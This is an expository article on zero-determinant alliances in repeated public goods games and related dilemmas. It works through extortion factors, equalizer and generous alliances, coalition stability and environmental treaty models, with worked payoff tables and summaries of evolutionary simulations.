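| 1 | 1.64 | 2.57 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.88 | 2.14 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 1.29 | 0.29 |
| 5 | No limit | 0.93 | 0 |
| 6 | No limit | 0.78 | 0 |

In a strategy alliance with equal weights, each ally needs only a strategy that a single player could enforce. Up to four allies reach the maximum factor when each uses the lowest slope available to a lone extortioner, 11/18. Five allies need a milder strategy. If each has a slope of 0.67 (an individual extortion factor of about 1.5), their effective slope is 0.01 and their joint factor is 100.

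The maximum factor depends on the alliance's share of the group, not on the group's size, because multiplying n and k by the same number leaves the formula unchanged. With r = 3, an alliance of half the group can enforce a factor of up to 3 whether the group has ten members or ten thousand. A single player has less influence in a larger group because one player is a smaller share of it.

### A larger share and a larger payoff

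With a high extortion factor, allies earn much more than outsiders but may still earn less than under full cooperation. If all k allies contribute in a round, each gives c and gets back rkc/n from the alliance's contributions. Contributing together therefore changes each ally's payoff by c(rk/n − 1), whatever the outsiders do. This is negative if the alliance has fewer than n/r members and positive if it has more.

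Against outsiders who always contribute, a synchronized alliance therefore gains from withholding only if it has fewer than n/r members. In the group of seven with r = 3, that means one or two members. In the table's alliances of three or more, each ally earns less than the 2 it would earn under full cooperation.

Two cases with c = 1 show the difference. Both are arithmetic from the model and assume outsiders who always contribute.

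- **Seven players, r = 3, four allies, extortion factor 4.** Each ally earns 2 when the allies contribute and 1.29 when they withhold, while each outsider earns 2 or 0.29. To keep the ratio at four to one, the allies contribute in one round out of 43. Each ally then averages about 1.30 and each outsider about 0.33. The allies are far ahead of the outsiders but give up 0.70 per round compared with full cooperation.
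- **Six players, r = 1.5, two allies, extortion factor 10.** Everyone earns 0.5 when the allies contribute. When they withhold, each ally earns 1 and each outsider earns nothing. The allies contribute in two rounds out of eleven and average about 0.91, against 0.09 for each outsider. Here extortion also beats the 0.5 from full cooperation.

Two allies can choose such a high factor in the second case because they make up exactly the critical share of one third, and they profit from withholding because they number fewer than 6/1.5, or four. An alliance can enforce unlimited extortion factors and still profit from withholding only if its share of the group is at least 1 − 1/r and below 1/r, which is possible only when r is below 2. At r = 3, an alliance small enough to profit from withholding cannot enforce a factor of 2 or more.

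Extortion looks even less attractive if the three outsiders in the first case form an extortionate alliance of their own, because everyone then averages zero, as when two extortioners meet in the two-player game.

### Equalizer and generous alliances

An equalizer alliance can fix the outsiders' average payoff at l if the outsiders average at most l when the allies withhold and at least l when the allies contribute. With c = 1, the outsiders can average up to r(n−k)/n − 1 without the allies' help, by all contributing. They get at least rk/n when the allies contribute, even if the outsiders themselves contribute in a way that lowers their average as far as it will go, provided the alliance is below the critical share. So l must lie between

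r(n−k)/n − 1 and rk/n

and also between 0 and r − 1, the payoffs from mutual defection and full cooperation.

In the group of seven with r = 3, two allies are too few to act as an equalizer. Three allies can fix the outsiders' average at any value from 0.71 to 1.29, four from 0.29 to 1.71, and five or six from 0 to 2. If four allies fix it at 1 and the outsiders never contribute, the allies contribute in seven rounds out of twelve and average 0.42. If the outsiders always contribute, the allies contribute in only five rounds out of twelve and average 1.58. The outsiders average 1 in both cases, so their choice changes only the allies' average.

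By the formula for l, an equalizer alliance needs at least (r − 1)/(2r) of the group's members, half the critical share for unlimited extortion. An alliance that reaches the full critical share can set the outsiders' average payoff anywhere from the mutual-defection payoff to the full-cooperation payoff.

| Multiplication factor r | Share needed to fix outsiders' payoff at some value | Share needed to fix it at any value, or to extort without limit |
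|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 8% | 17% |
| 1.5 | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 40% | 80% |

The weights matter most for equalizers. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, the preprint in which Hilbe and colleagues first presented the theory, covers only strategy alliances that weight everyone equally. To enforce an equalizer, these alliances need four members in the group of seven, and half the players instead of a third in very large groups with r = 3. If three allies in the group of seven give each fellow ally a weight of 1/4 and each outsider 1/8, they can fix the outsiders' average payoff as well as a synchronized alliance of three can.

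Wang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Egoistic Incentives Based on Zero-Determinant Alliances for Large-Scale Systems*, derive the same minimum share and the same range of values for allies who act alike in a game where some players move before others. Payoffs in their game are one unit higher because players keep whatever they do not contribute. They propose placing such alliances in computer networks to encourage users to cooperate, and their simulations show cooperation rising as they add ZD players. But the simulations set r at more than twice the number of players, n. Whenever r is above n, players get back more than they contribute, so these results are weak evidence about games in which players gain by free riding.

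Generous alliances have the same limits as extortionate ones. In the group of seven, four generous allies can each bear a loss up to 4.5 times an outsider's loss. They reach this limit by always contributing. If the outsiders never contribute, each ally earns 0.71 and each outsider 1.71, which are 1.29 and 0.29 less than they would earn under full cooperation.

Five allies can go further and guarantee the two outsiders an average payoff of 2, whatever the outsiders do. If the outsiders never contribute, the allies can do this by contributing in fourteen rounds out of fifteen, and they still average 1.07 each. A single generous player facing six people who never contribute always loses money. Five allies make a profit because there are more than n/r of them, so each gets back more from the allies' contributions than they put in.

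### Alliances in other games

The addition of the allies' relations does not depend on the payoffs of the public goods game, so alliances can enforce linear relations in other social dilemmas as well. How much they gain depends on the game. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one volunteer is enough to give everyone the benefit b, even a very large alliance remains limited. The decisive round is the one in which all the allies hold back and exactly one outsider volunteers at a cost of c. The allies get b, and the outsiders average b − c/(n−k). The maximum extortion factor is therefore

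(n−k)b / ((n−k)b − c)

With seven players, b = 1.5 and c = 1, the maximum rises from 1.125 for a single player to 1.15 for two allies, 1.29 for four, 1.5 for five and 3 for six. No alliance can enforce more than 3, or b/(b − c), at these payoffs, because the one remaining outsider can always secure b − c by volunteering and no ally can earn more than b. In the public goods game, by contrast, an outsider who contributes alone makes a loss.

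In the volunteer's dilemma, an alliance can use an equalizer strategy only if it includes all players but one, and it can fix the outsider's payoff only at b − c, which is 0.5 in the example. An outsider who always volunteers earns 0.5 whatever the allies do. To hold an outsider who never volunteers to the same average, a synchronized alliance volunteers in one round out of three, so the outsider earns 1.5 in that round and nothing in the other two.

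Alliances also exist in the Cournot oligopoly game, a standard model of competing firms in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025), in *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, prove that any alliance that leaves out at least one firm can make its members' average profit equal to that of the outsiders. The allies do this by switching between producing as much as they can and each producing a smaller amount, which would bring the price down to cost if every firm produced it.

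The method works because the allies never earn less than the outsider at the lower level. Suppose two of three firms are allies, and each ally makes 1/3 of a unit. The price at zero output is 1 above the unit cost, and each unit of output lowers the price by 1.

- If the outsider makes only 1/6, the price stays 1/6 above cost. Each ally earns 1/18 and the outsider 1/36.
- If the outsider makes 2/3, the price falls 1/3 below cost. Each ally loses 1/9 and the outsider loses 2/9.

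When the allies flood the market, the price drops to zero, and they lose at least as much as the outsider. By choosing when to do this, they can exactly offset their earlier advantage, which makes the alliance fair but can be expensive for everyone.

### Alliances among random outsiders

A group's position on the line defined by a payoff relation depends on the outsiders' strategies. In the preprint, Hilbe and colleagues tested this by simulating the seven-player public goods game, again with r = 3 and c = 1. They compared alliances of different sizes that used proportional Tit-for-Tat, an extortionate strategy or a generous strategy, the last two with an individual slope of 0.85. The outsiders used randomly drawn memory-one strategies, and the results were averages over 500 random groups. No type of alliance did best on all three measures.

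Extortionate alliances had the largest relative advantage, measured as the allies' average payoff divided by the outsiders'. This follows from the formula for the joint extortion factor, which, with an individual slope of 0.85, rises from 1.18 for a single player to 1.43 for four allies and 10 for six.

Fair alliances reduced inequality the most, measured as the variance of payoffs across the whole group. Every fair ally earns exactly the group's average and so adds nothing to the variance. Inequality among the outsiders remains, but there are fewer outsiders as the alliance grows.

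Generous alliances earned the highest absolute payoffs once they were large enough, even though their members earned less than the outsiders. The preprint attributes this to retaliation. When outsiders withhold contributions, fair and extortionate allies do the same, which also hurts their fellow allies. Generous allies avoid much of that damage. The n/r threshold is consistent with this result. With two allies, each loses 0.14 for every extra round in which both contribute, but with three, each gains 0.29 when all contribute, even if the outsiders do not respond.

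The result for generous alliances is the least certain of the three, because the algebra does not guarantee it. It depends on outsiders whose strategies are a random mixture and stay fixed throughout the game. Such outsiders don't learn that an extortionate alliance would reward them for contributing more, or how much they could exploit a generous one.

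## Whether outsiders comply and allies stay together

An extortionate alliance earns most when the outsiders contribute in every round. The outsiders' average payoff is also highest then, because the payoff relation makes it rise with the allies' payoff. Hilbe and colleagues therefore describe full contribution as the outsiders' best collective reply. But the relation applies only to their average, and an individual outsider may do better by not contributing while the others do.

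### The outsiders' own free-rider problem

A lone outsider cannot rely on other outsiders to cooperate in its place. In the two-player game, as Hilbe and colleagues noted in 2013, a ZD player can make unconditional cooperation the co-player's best choice. An alliance of all players but one can do the same in a larger group, because the outsiders' average payoff is then the last player's own payoff.

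With several outsiders, the two come apart. In the earlier game with six players, r = 1.5 and c = 1, two synchronized allies enforced an extortion factor of 10. These are the long-run payoffs if each of the four outsiders either always contributes or never does:

| Outsiders who contribute | Each ally | Each contributing outsider | Each withholding outsider | Outsiders' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
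| 4 | 0.91 | 0.09 | – | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.68 | −0.18 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.23 | −0.73 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

If all four players contribute, each gets 0.09. If an outsider stops contributing, the outsider gets 0.82 and the other three get −0.18 each. That is less than the 0 they would get if nobody contributed, so each of them now has a reason to stop too.

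The allies respond to contributions, but too weakly to make much difference to any one contributor. A contribution of one unit returns 0.25 units to the contributor directly, and the allies' response raises that to only 0.27.

The same calculation works for any ZD alliance in the public goods game. With c = 1, suppose k allies each contribute in a fraction x of rounds and the outsiders together contribute an average of Y units per round.

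1. Everyone's share of the pot averages P = r(kx + Y)/n.
2. Each ally averages P − x, and the outsiders average P − Y/(n−k).
3. The payoff relation, with effective slope e, links these two averages and so determines x. Each extra unit from the outsiders then raises P by r′/(n−k), where

r′ = 1 + e(r − 1) / [e + (1 − e)rk/n]

In effect, the outsiders play a public goods game of their own, with n − k players and a multiplication factor of r′. The alliance's baseline only adds a fixed amount to everyone's share of the pot. The result holds no matter how complicated the outsiders' strategies are, because long-run payoffs depend only on how often each player contributes.

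For a fair alliance, e is 1 and r′ equals r. Fair allies leave the outsiders with the original multiplication factor and fewer players to share with. A lower positive slope gives a smaller r′, and so a weaker reason to contribute. For two allies in the six-player game:

| Alliance | r′ | Each outsider if all four contribute | One outsider who withholds | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
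| Never contributes | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Extortionate, factor 10 | 1.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 | −0.18 |
| Extortionate, factor 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous, slope 1/2 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| Fair | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.13 |

Even against the fair alliance, an outsider gets 1.13 by withholding and 0.5 by contributing if the other three contribute unconditionally. An outsider gains from contributing only if r′ is larger than the number of outsiders. Since r′ is at most r for these strategies, even a fair alliance must leave fewer than r outsiders, which means only one when r is below 2.

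Outsiders can still keep one another contributing, as any group can in a repeated game. If all four stop contributing for good once one of them withholds, a free rider ends up with 0. But under the extortionate alliance with factor 10, each outsider stands to lose only 0.09 per round, compared with 0.5 under the fair alliance, so one who doubts that the others will contribute has little reason to risk contributing.

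### Outsiders who adapt

*Cooperation and control in multiplayer social dilemmas* simulates alliances with a fixed ZD strategy facing outsiders who adapt to them. The outsiders started as unconditional defectors. Fair alliances led to the most cooperation and extortionate alliances to the least.

The formula for r′ shows why fair alliances succeed. In the group of seven with r = 3, an outsider who contributes one unit gets back the following amounts, including the effect of the allies' response. The right-hand column uses the individual slope of 0.85 from the preprint's simulations with random outsiders.

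| Allies | Fair | Extortionate or generous, slope 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.08 |

An outsider who changes strategy only when doing so raises its payoff will start contributing if it gets back more than 1 for each unit it contributes. Five fair allies are enough to raise the return above 1, and the second outsider then gains by contributing whether or not the first one does. Five extortionate or generous allies with a slope of 0.85 are not enough, because an outsider still loses 0.14 on each unit it contributes. Five extortionate allies would have to keep their joint extortion factor below about 1.47 to make contributing worthwhile.

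The formula does not explain why extortionate alliances did worse than generous ones. At equal slopes, both offer the same reward for an extra contribution, so the gap must come from something else, such as the slopes chosen or how the outsiders searched for better strategies.

Adaptation also changes which alliance looks best. Large generous alliances earned the highest payoffs against random outsiders whose strategies never changed, because they avoided retaliation that hurt their own members. Retaliation becomes useful when outsiders adapt, because it makes free riding less profitable. In Press and Dyson's simulations, the learning co-player always ended up cooperating fully with an extortioner, but it had no fellow outsiders to rely on.

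### Why allies might break the agreement

The theory assumes that the agreement among allies is binding. Without that assumption, each ally has the same incentive to defect as any other player, because withholding one contribution raises its payoff by c(1 − r/n) if nobody responds.

In the six-player example, if one of the two extortionate allies secretly withheld whenever both were due to contribute, and the other carried on as before, the one who withheld would get 1.05 instead of 0.91. The temptation is larger in an alliance that contributes more. In the group of seven, the five allies who guaranteed two free riders an average payoff of 2 earned 1.07 each, but one of them could get 1.60 by withholding while the other four kept contributing. Allies could remove the temptation by letting one representative make every decision, and groups in some later experiments elected one to do this.

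In a strategy alliance, the others do respond, because each of them goes on applying the agreed ZD strategy and treats the deserter as one more outsider. Suppose that everyone in the group of seven is contributing and earning 2 when one fair ally begins to withhold in every round. The returns in the last table show what the deserter gives up:

- A deserter from an alliance of four faces three fair allies, loses a return of 0.75 on each unit withheld and ends up with 2.25.
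- A deserter from an alliance of five faces four and still gets 2.
- A deserter from an alliance of six gets 1.5.
- If all seven were allies, a deserter gets 0.

A fair alliance of six or seven members can stay together without a binding agreement, as long as the others actually stop contributing when someone deserts.

Hilbe and colleagues approached stability from the other side by asking when the last outsider would want to join. They considered games in which full cooperation is best for the group and full defection is worst, and supposed that all players but one already use the same ZD strategy. The last player cannot do better than to adopt it too in three cases:

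- The n − 1 allies act as an equalizer, so nothing the last player does changes that player's payoff.
- Their baseline is the full-cooperation payoff and their effective slope is positive.
- Their baseline is the mutual-defection payoff and their effective slope is negative, a type of strategy that the preprint calls selfish.

Extortionate alliances fail this test because they need an outsider who contributes. If six allies in the group of seven enforce an extortion factor of 10, the seventh player can get 0.08 by always contributing, which gives each ally 0.83. All seven get 0 if that player joins the alliance.

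A generous alliance can also fail by being too generous. The second condition requires each player's own slope to exceed (n−2)/(n−1), which is 5/6 in the group of seven. Six allies with a slope of 2/3 would have an effective slope of −1 and would compensate so fully for the last player's free riding that this player would earn 2.48, more than the 2 from joining in.

The preprint concludes more broadly that generosity becomes self-enforcing once a generous alliance reaches a critical size, whatever the remaining outsiders do. Its proof covers only an alliance of all players but one. In the group of seven, five generous allies with a slope of 0.85 do not make contributing worthwhile for either outsider, so the critical size at that slope is six.

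An alliance's stability also depends on what its members want. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that people who dislike inequality would have little reason to leave a fair alliance, even if they could earn more outside it. They leave open how alliances form and whether evolution would favour some alliances over others. On the second question, they cite a 2011 review of models of coalition and alliance formation by Mesterton-Gibbons, Gavrilets, Gravner and Akçay.

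### Coalitions that anyone can leave

Economists have studied the formation problem since the 1990s in work on environmental treaties, which no higher authority can force a country to join. In their standard model, each country first decides whether to join a coalition. The members then choose the actions that maximise their joint payoff, while each outsider maximises its own.

A coalition is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, trace these conditions to 1983 work by d'Aspremont and colleagues on price-fixing cartels.

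In the public goods game, outsiders never contribute, because the second stage happens only once. Members contribute only if there are at least n/r of them, which is also the minimum number of allies needed to gain by contributing together. In the group of seven with r = 3, the minimum is three members.

| Members | Each member | Each outsider | A member who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.29 | 0 |
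| 4 | 0.71 | 1.71 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 2.14 | 1.71 |
| 6 | 1.57 | 2.57 | 2.14 |
| 7 | 2 | – | 2.57 |

Only the coalition of three is stable. If one of its members leaves, the other two stop contributing and everyone gets 0. In any larger coalition, the others keep contributing after a member leaves, so a member gains by leaving. A fourth player has no reason to join the coalition of three, because joining would lower its payoff from 1.29 to 0.71. The stable coalition is the smallest with at least n/r members, and here it gives the group a total payoff of 6, compared with 14 under full cooperation.

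If n/r is a whole number, the smallest coalition only breaks even, so its members may as well contribute nothing. With six players and r = 1.5, this happens at four members. In the extortion example, which uses the same numbers, the four outsiders would get nothing by contributing if the two allies never contributed. The allies raise the outsiders' payoff to 0.09 by contributing occasionally.

If the outsiders formed a coalition of the economists' kind, this small profit could lead more of them to contribute than under a fair alliance. Under the extortionate alliance, all four would join, because if one left, the other three would lose money by contributing and would stop. Under a fair alliance, three contributing outsiders still make a profit of 0.13 each, so the fourth can leave and collect 1.13. The group's total contributions would still be slightly higher under the fair alliance, at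 4.5 units per round against 4.36, because fair allies contribute more themselves. Whether the fair alliance is better at encouraging outsiders to contribute therefore depends on whether they adjust one by one or can commit to a coalition.

### How large a stable coalition can be

Grabisch and colleagues credit the first models of environmental treaties, by Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) and Barrett (1994), with showing that typically only two or three countries will join without extra incentives. In the usual version, countries choose how much to emit, not just whether to contribute. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006) showed that when benefits and costs are quadratic, at most four countries join, however many there are.

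The linear public goods game has no such fixed limit. In a group of 100, the stable coalition has 34 members at r = 3 and 84 at r = 1.2. But a lower r also reduces the gain from cooperating, and at r = 1.2 full cooperation gives each player a payoff of only 0.2.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, made this inverse relationship his central result. His linear model includes the public goods game as a special case, with every player gaining rc/n from each contribution. Everyone joins only if the other n − 1 players would make no profit by contributing without the last, which requires

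r ≤ n/(n−1)

For two hundred countries, r can then be at most about 1.005, so the total gain from full cooperation would be barely larger than one country's contribution. Barrett concludes that a worldwide agreement can sustain itself only when the world has little to gain from it.

A single player can extort without limit under this same condition, because in both cases the other n − 1 players cannot profit while the last one free rides.

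### Whether the threat to stop is credible

Research on environmental agreements has usually modelled cooperation as a one-shot game, according to the literature review in *How to cooperate in the emissions game*. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, examined both one-shot and repeated games and found that agreements could do little in either, even though a group in a repeated game can agree to stop contributing as soon as anyone deserts.

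The repeated version also requires renegotiation-proofness, which means that the players who have to carry out a punishment must not all prefer to call it off. In the group of seven with r = 3, if six players stop contributing after one deserts, they get 0 each. If they kept contributing, they would get 1.57 each. None of the six can gain by contributing alone during the punishment, but all of them would gain by agreeing to abandon it, and diplomats who meet face to face can make such an agreement.

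Barrett sets two conditions for the other players to credibly punish a deserter by withholding their contributions. First, they must do at least as well by withholding as by contributing without the deserter. Second, when the deserter later contributes to make amends, they must prefer to keep withholding until the punishment is complete. In the public goods game, the first condition requires 0 ≥ r(n−1)/n − 1, and the second requires r/n ≥ r − 1. Both reduce to r ≤ n/(n−1), the limit from the one-shot model.

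Barrett also concludes that assuming every member complies does not increase the size of the largest stable agreement in the linear game. The one-shot model makes this assumption, in line with some scholars of international law, who hold that countries generally keep their promises and that treaties therefore need no sanctions. The assumption makes no difference because the worst a member can do is behave like a non-member, so a threat strong enough to stop countries from leaving is also strong enough to stop them from cheating.

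That is a reason to worry less about the binding agreement in the theory of ZD alliances than about who would enter it. These alliances do worse on the renegotiation test. If everyone in the group of seven belongs to a fair alliance and one member deserts, the other six are supposed to withdraw their contributions and give up 1.57 each. Four extortionate allies lose 0.71 each in every round they withhold together. Members of both alliances would be tempted to relent. The two extortionate allies in the six-player game would not, because they number fewer than n/r and so gain by carrying out their threat.

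### Foresight, exit costs and the missing theory

Some later treaty models allow larger coalitions by changing what players expect after a departure. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis assume farsighted countries, which consider whether one departure will lead to others. In the group of seven with r = 3, a player who leaves a coalition of six can expect others to leave until the coalition reaches the stable size of three. That player would then get 1.29, less than the 1.57 from staying, so a coalition of six is also stable. Full cooperation still fails, because a player who leaves a coalition of seven can expect the other six to stay and gets 2.57.

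Grabisch and colleagues model coalition formation as countries joining or leaving one at a time until none wants to move. They find that a charge for leaving can produce larger stable coalitions. With seven countries, a member of any coalition larger than three gains 0.57 by leaving, so a charge above that amount would keep all seven together. However, someone would have to collect the charge, and Canada was able to withdraw from the Kyoto Protocol after signing it.

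None of these models includes ZD strategies. Their coalitions choose the best action for their members, whereas a ZD alliance follows a rule that controls the outsiders' payoffs, even when this lowers its members' own payoffs. A theory of how ZD alliances form would have to explain why players commit to such a rule, and little has been published on this since 2014.

In the computer-network study by Wang and colleagues, an optimisation program, rather than the users themselves, selects the zero-determinant (ZD) players who form the alliance and places them where they raise cooperation most. In a network of 80 users with many connections, almost all the ordinary users cooperate once there are more than five ZD players. In a star-shaped network, where every user connects only to the centre, one ZD player at the centre raises the average probability of cooperation to 73%, and adding more has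 no effect.

These simulations also leave out the outsiders' free-rider problem. Each ordinary user plays a separate game against the ZD players among their neighbours and is the only outsider in it. The alliance rewards that user for cooperating and punishes them for defecting, without affecting anyone else.

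## Which strategies keep a whole group cooperating, 2014 to 2022

Without a binding agreement, cooperation lasts only if no player gains by abandoning the strategy that sustains it. *Cooperation and control in multiplayer social dilemmas* identified which zero-determinant (ZD) strategies, and which simpler rules that involve no chance, meet this requirement. Later studies used simulations to test whether populations whose members copy one another would adopt such strategies and keep them.

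### How generous an equilibrium can be

Suppose that n − 1 players use the same ZD strategy and the last player does anything at all. The n − 1 players are in effect an alliance with a single outsider, so the alliance formula applies. If each of them earns A in the long run and the last player earns B, then

B − l = e(A − l), where e = s(n−1) − (n−2)

If the slope is below 1, the strategy can sustain full cooperation only if its baseline l equals the full-cooperation payoff, rc − c. The sign of e then determines whether the last player can gain by deviating.

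- If e is positive, B can exceed l only if A does too. All n players would then earn more than under full cooperation, which is impossible because full cooperation gives the group its highest total payoff.
- If e is zero, B equals l whatever the last player does.
- If e is negative, B exceeds l as soon as A falls below it. A last player who never contributes brings this about, and so gains.

A generous strategy is therefore a cooperative Nash equilibrium if its slope is at least (n−2)/(n−1). This minimum rises with the group size n, so larger groups allow less generosity.

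| Group size | Lowest slope | Most a generous player can lose for each unit that co-players lose on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | No limit |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 5/6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 18/19 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 98/99 | 1.01 |

At r = 3, a single player in the group of seven can have a generosity of up to 1.64, but if everyone were that generous, a player would gain by free riding.

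Proportional Tit-for-Tat keeps a group of any size cooperating, provided the players start by contributing. A player who deviates always earns the same as everyone else, and the whole group cannot earn more than it does under full cooperation, so no one gains by deviating.

Extortionate strategies cannot sustain cooperation, because everyone earns 0 if all players use one. In the group of seven, universal extortion is an equilibrium if the slope is below 5/6 but not if it is above, and in that equilibrium players stop contributing.

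### What happens after a mistake

These proofs assume that players never contribute or withhold by accident. Mistakes affect the three kinds of strategy very differently, as adding up the ZD formula over a whole group shows. Suppose that K of the n players contributed in the last round, everyone uses the same strategy, and φ = 1/c. With g = 1 − (1 − s)(r − 1), the expected number of contributors in the next round is

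- K under proportional Tit-for-Tat
- n − g(n − K) under a generous strategy
- gK under an extortionate strategy

In the group of seven with r = 3 and a slope of 0.85, g is 0.7. On average, the number of non-contributors falls by 30% per round among generous players, and the number of contributors falls by 30% per round among extortioners.

Under proportional Tit-for-Tat, the number of contributors rises and falls at random until everyone contributes or nobody does. Since its expected value stays constant, one mistaken refusal in a cooperating group of seven leads back to full cooperation with probability 6/7 and to full defection with probability 1/7. One mistaken contribution in a defecting group leads to full cooperation with probability 1/7. If mistakes are rare, the group spends half its time in each state. Generous players lose a little when others free ride, but their generosity allows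 the group to return to cooperation.

### Rules without chance

A pure memory-one strategy prescribes either contributing or withholding, with certainty, after each possible outcome of the previous round. In a group of seven, each player has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, such strategies available. They are easy to test against a lone deviator because the other n − 1 players, who follow the same strategy, either all contribute or all withhold, so only four of the strategy's prescriptions matter.

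1. After a round of full cooperation, a player must contribute.
2. After contributing alongside all but one of the co-players, a player must withhold. Otherwise the deviator can free ride forever.
3. After a round in which nobody contributed, a player may contribute again only if r is large enough. A deviator who never contributes would get rc(n−1)/n in one round and 0 in the next. The average of these must not exceed rc − c, which gives r ≥ 2n/(n+1).
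4. After withholding in a round with exactly one contributor, a player may do either. A deviator who free rides and then makes amends by contributing alone averages (rc − c)/2, only half the full-cooperation payoff.

At r = 3, a quarter of all pure strategies for seven players meet these conditions. The best-known candidates are Grim, Win-Stay Lose-Shift and the threshold versions of Tit-for-Tat. The memory-one form of Grim contributes only if every player contributed in the previous round.

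| Strategy | Contributes after | Cooperative equilibrium for seven players | After one mistaken refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | A round in which all seven contributed | At any r | Nobody contributes |
| Tit-for-Tat, threshold 6 | A round in which all six co-players contributed | At any r | One player contributes in the next round, then nobody |
| Tit-for-Tat, threshold 5 | A round in which at least five co-players contributed | Never | Everyone contributes |
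| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | A round in which everyone contributed or nobody did | If r is at least 1.75 | Nobody contributes in the next round, then everyone does |

Under Grim and the strict threshold rule, players punish free riders so thoroughly that nobody resumes contributing unless at least six players contribute by mistake in the same round. Under the looser threshold rule, players keep contributing after someone makes a mistake, but they also keep contributing alongside a permanent free rider.

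Players using Win-Stay Lose-Shift punish a defection for one round and then cooperate again. At r = 3, a player who never contributes alternates between 2.57 and 0 and averages 1.29, less than the 2 from full cooperation. At r = 1.5, the same player averages 0.64, more than the 0.5 from full cooperation, so Win-Stay Lose-Shift is no longer an equilibrium. The minimum r for equilibrium rises with group size but never reaches 2. With two players it is 4/3, so a contribution must give the partner at least twice what the contributor loses. Errors also matter in the two-player game, where Win-Stay Lose-Shift is evolutionarily stable only if they are rare enough, according to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*.

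Even when each player rarely makes a mistake, someone in a large group often does. Players who all use Win-Stay Lose-Shift always intend the same move, so they all cooperate in a round only if nobody makes a mistake in that round or the one before. If each of n players errs with probability ε, the group cooperates fully in about (1 − ε)²ⁿ of all rounds. With ε = 0.01, that is 87% of rounds for seven players but only 13% for a hundred.

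### Evolution in pairs

A game with thousands of cooperative equilibria also has many in which nobody contributes, and the proofs do not establish which kind players will reach. Evolutionary models address this by letting successful strategies spread through a population. The first such models covered the two-player game.

Hilbe and colleagues analysed a population in which everyone uses the same ZD strategy except for a few players who try slightly different ones. The population shifts towards the deviation that earns the highest payoff. Slopes do not change, because players with the same baseline earn that baseline whatever their slopes. The baseline rises if the slope is positive and falls if it is negative. Generosity therefore replaces extortion, because a player who accepts extortioners' terms earns something, while extortioners earn nothing from one another.

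This argument is weaker in a small population, because a player who helps an opponent also helps a noticeable share of its competitors. Extortion can last in a population of N only if the extortion factor is at least N − 1. Any extortioner meets that condition in a population of two, but in a population of 100 the factor must be at least 99.

Extortioners nevertheless helped populations reach cooperation. When Hilbe and colleagues barred all strategies close to extortion from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size, and the largest population hardly ever reached cooperation. A lone generous player earns less than the unconditional defectors around it, but an extortioner earns as much as they do and can spread by chance. In a population of extortioners, cooperating then raises a player's payoff.

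Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also found that evolution favours generosity in two-player games. A large share of generous strategies are robust, meaning no other strategy has a selective advantage when it first appears in a population using one of them. But unconditional cooperators earn as much as generous players in a cooperative population and can replace them by chance, which lets defectors spread again.

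### Copying in groups of four and eight

*Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* tested whether the same cycle occurs in public goods games. It simulated a population of 100 players with five available strategies: always withholding, always contributing, proportional Tit-for-Tat, an extortionate strategy, and a generous strategy. The extortionate and generous strategies both had a slope of 0.8. The multiplication factor was 2, and each contribution cost 1.

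Each strategy's expected payoff came from play in randomly formed groups. In each step, one randomly chosen player compared payoffs with another and copied the other's strategy with a probability that rose with the other player's payoff advantage. The probability was 50% if both earned the same, 73% if the other earned 0.1 more and over 99% if the other earned 0.5 more. Occasionally a player switched to a random strategy instead.

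All runs started with a population of players who never contributed. In groups of four, generous players could not spread when always withholding was the only other strategy, because a lone generous player earns −0.11 among three defectors. They could spread when either the extortionate strategy or proportional Tit-for-Tat was added. Players using these strategies never contribute among defectors, so everyone earns 0 and chance alone decides who copies whom. Once enough players had switched to one of these strategies by chance, generous players took over. With all five strategies present, the population cycled between cooperation and defection, as in the two-player game.

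In groups of eight, the population settled on defection or extortion. The equation for a lone deviator explains why. A defector among generous players pulls their payoff A below the baseline, and so earns more than the baseline exactly when e is negative. Since e = s(n−1) − (n−2), this happens when

n > (2 − s)/(1 − s)

For a slope of 0.8, the right-hand side is 1.2/0.2 = 6, so a defector breaks even in groups of six and defectors can invade larger groups.

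In the other half of the cycle, a lone generous player among extortioners profits only if e is positive. Extortion therefore stops leading to generosity at the same group size at which generosity stops being stable. Under the model's parameters, each player earns 1 if everyone is generous and 0 if everyone extorts.

| Group size | One defector among generous players | Each of those generous players | One generous player among extortioners | Each of those extortioners |
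|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.51 | −0.06 | 0.15 |

In the group of four, the generous player earns less than each extortioner in the group but more than extortioners earn on average. With only one generous player in a population of 100, most extortioners meet only each other, and their average payoff is below 0.01.

The simulations for other group sizes matched the formula. Generous strategies were the most common in groups of fewer than six, and selfish ones in larger groups. The turning point depends on the slope, which was set to 0.8. A slope of 0.9 would move it to eleven players but make the strategy less generous.

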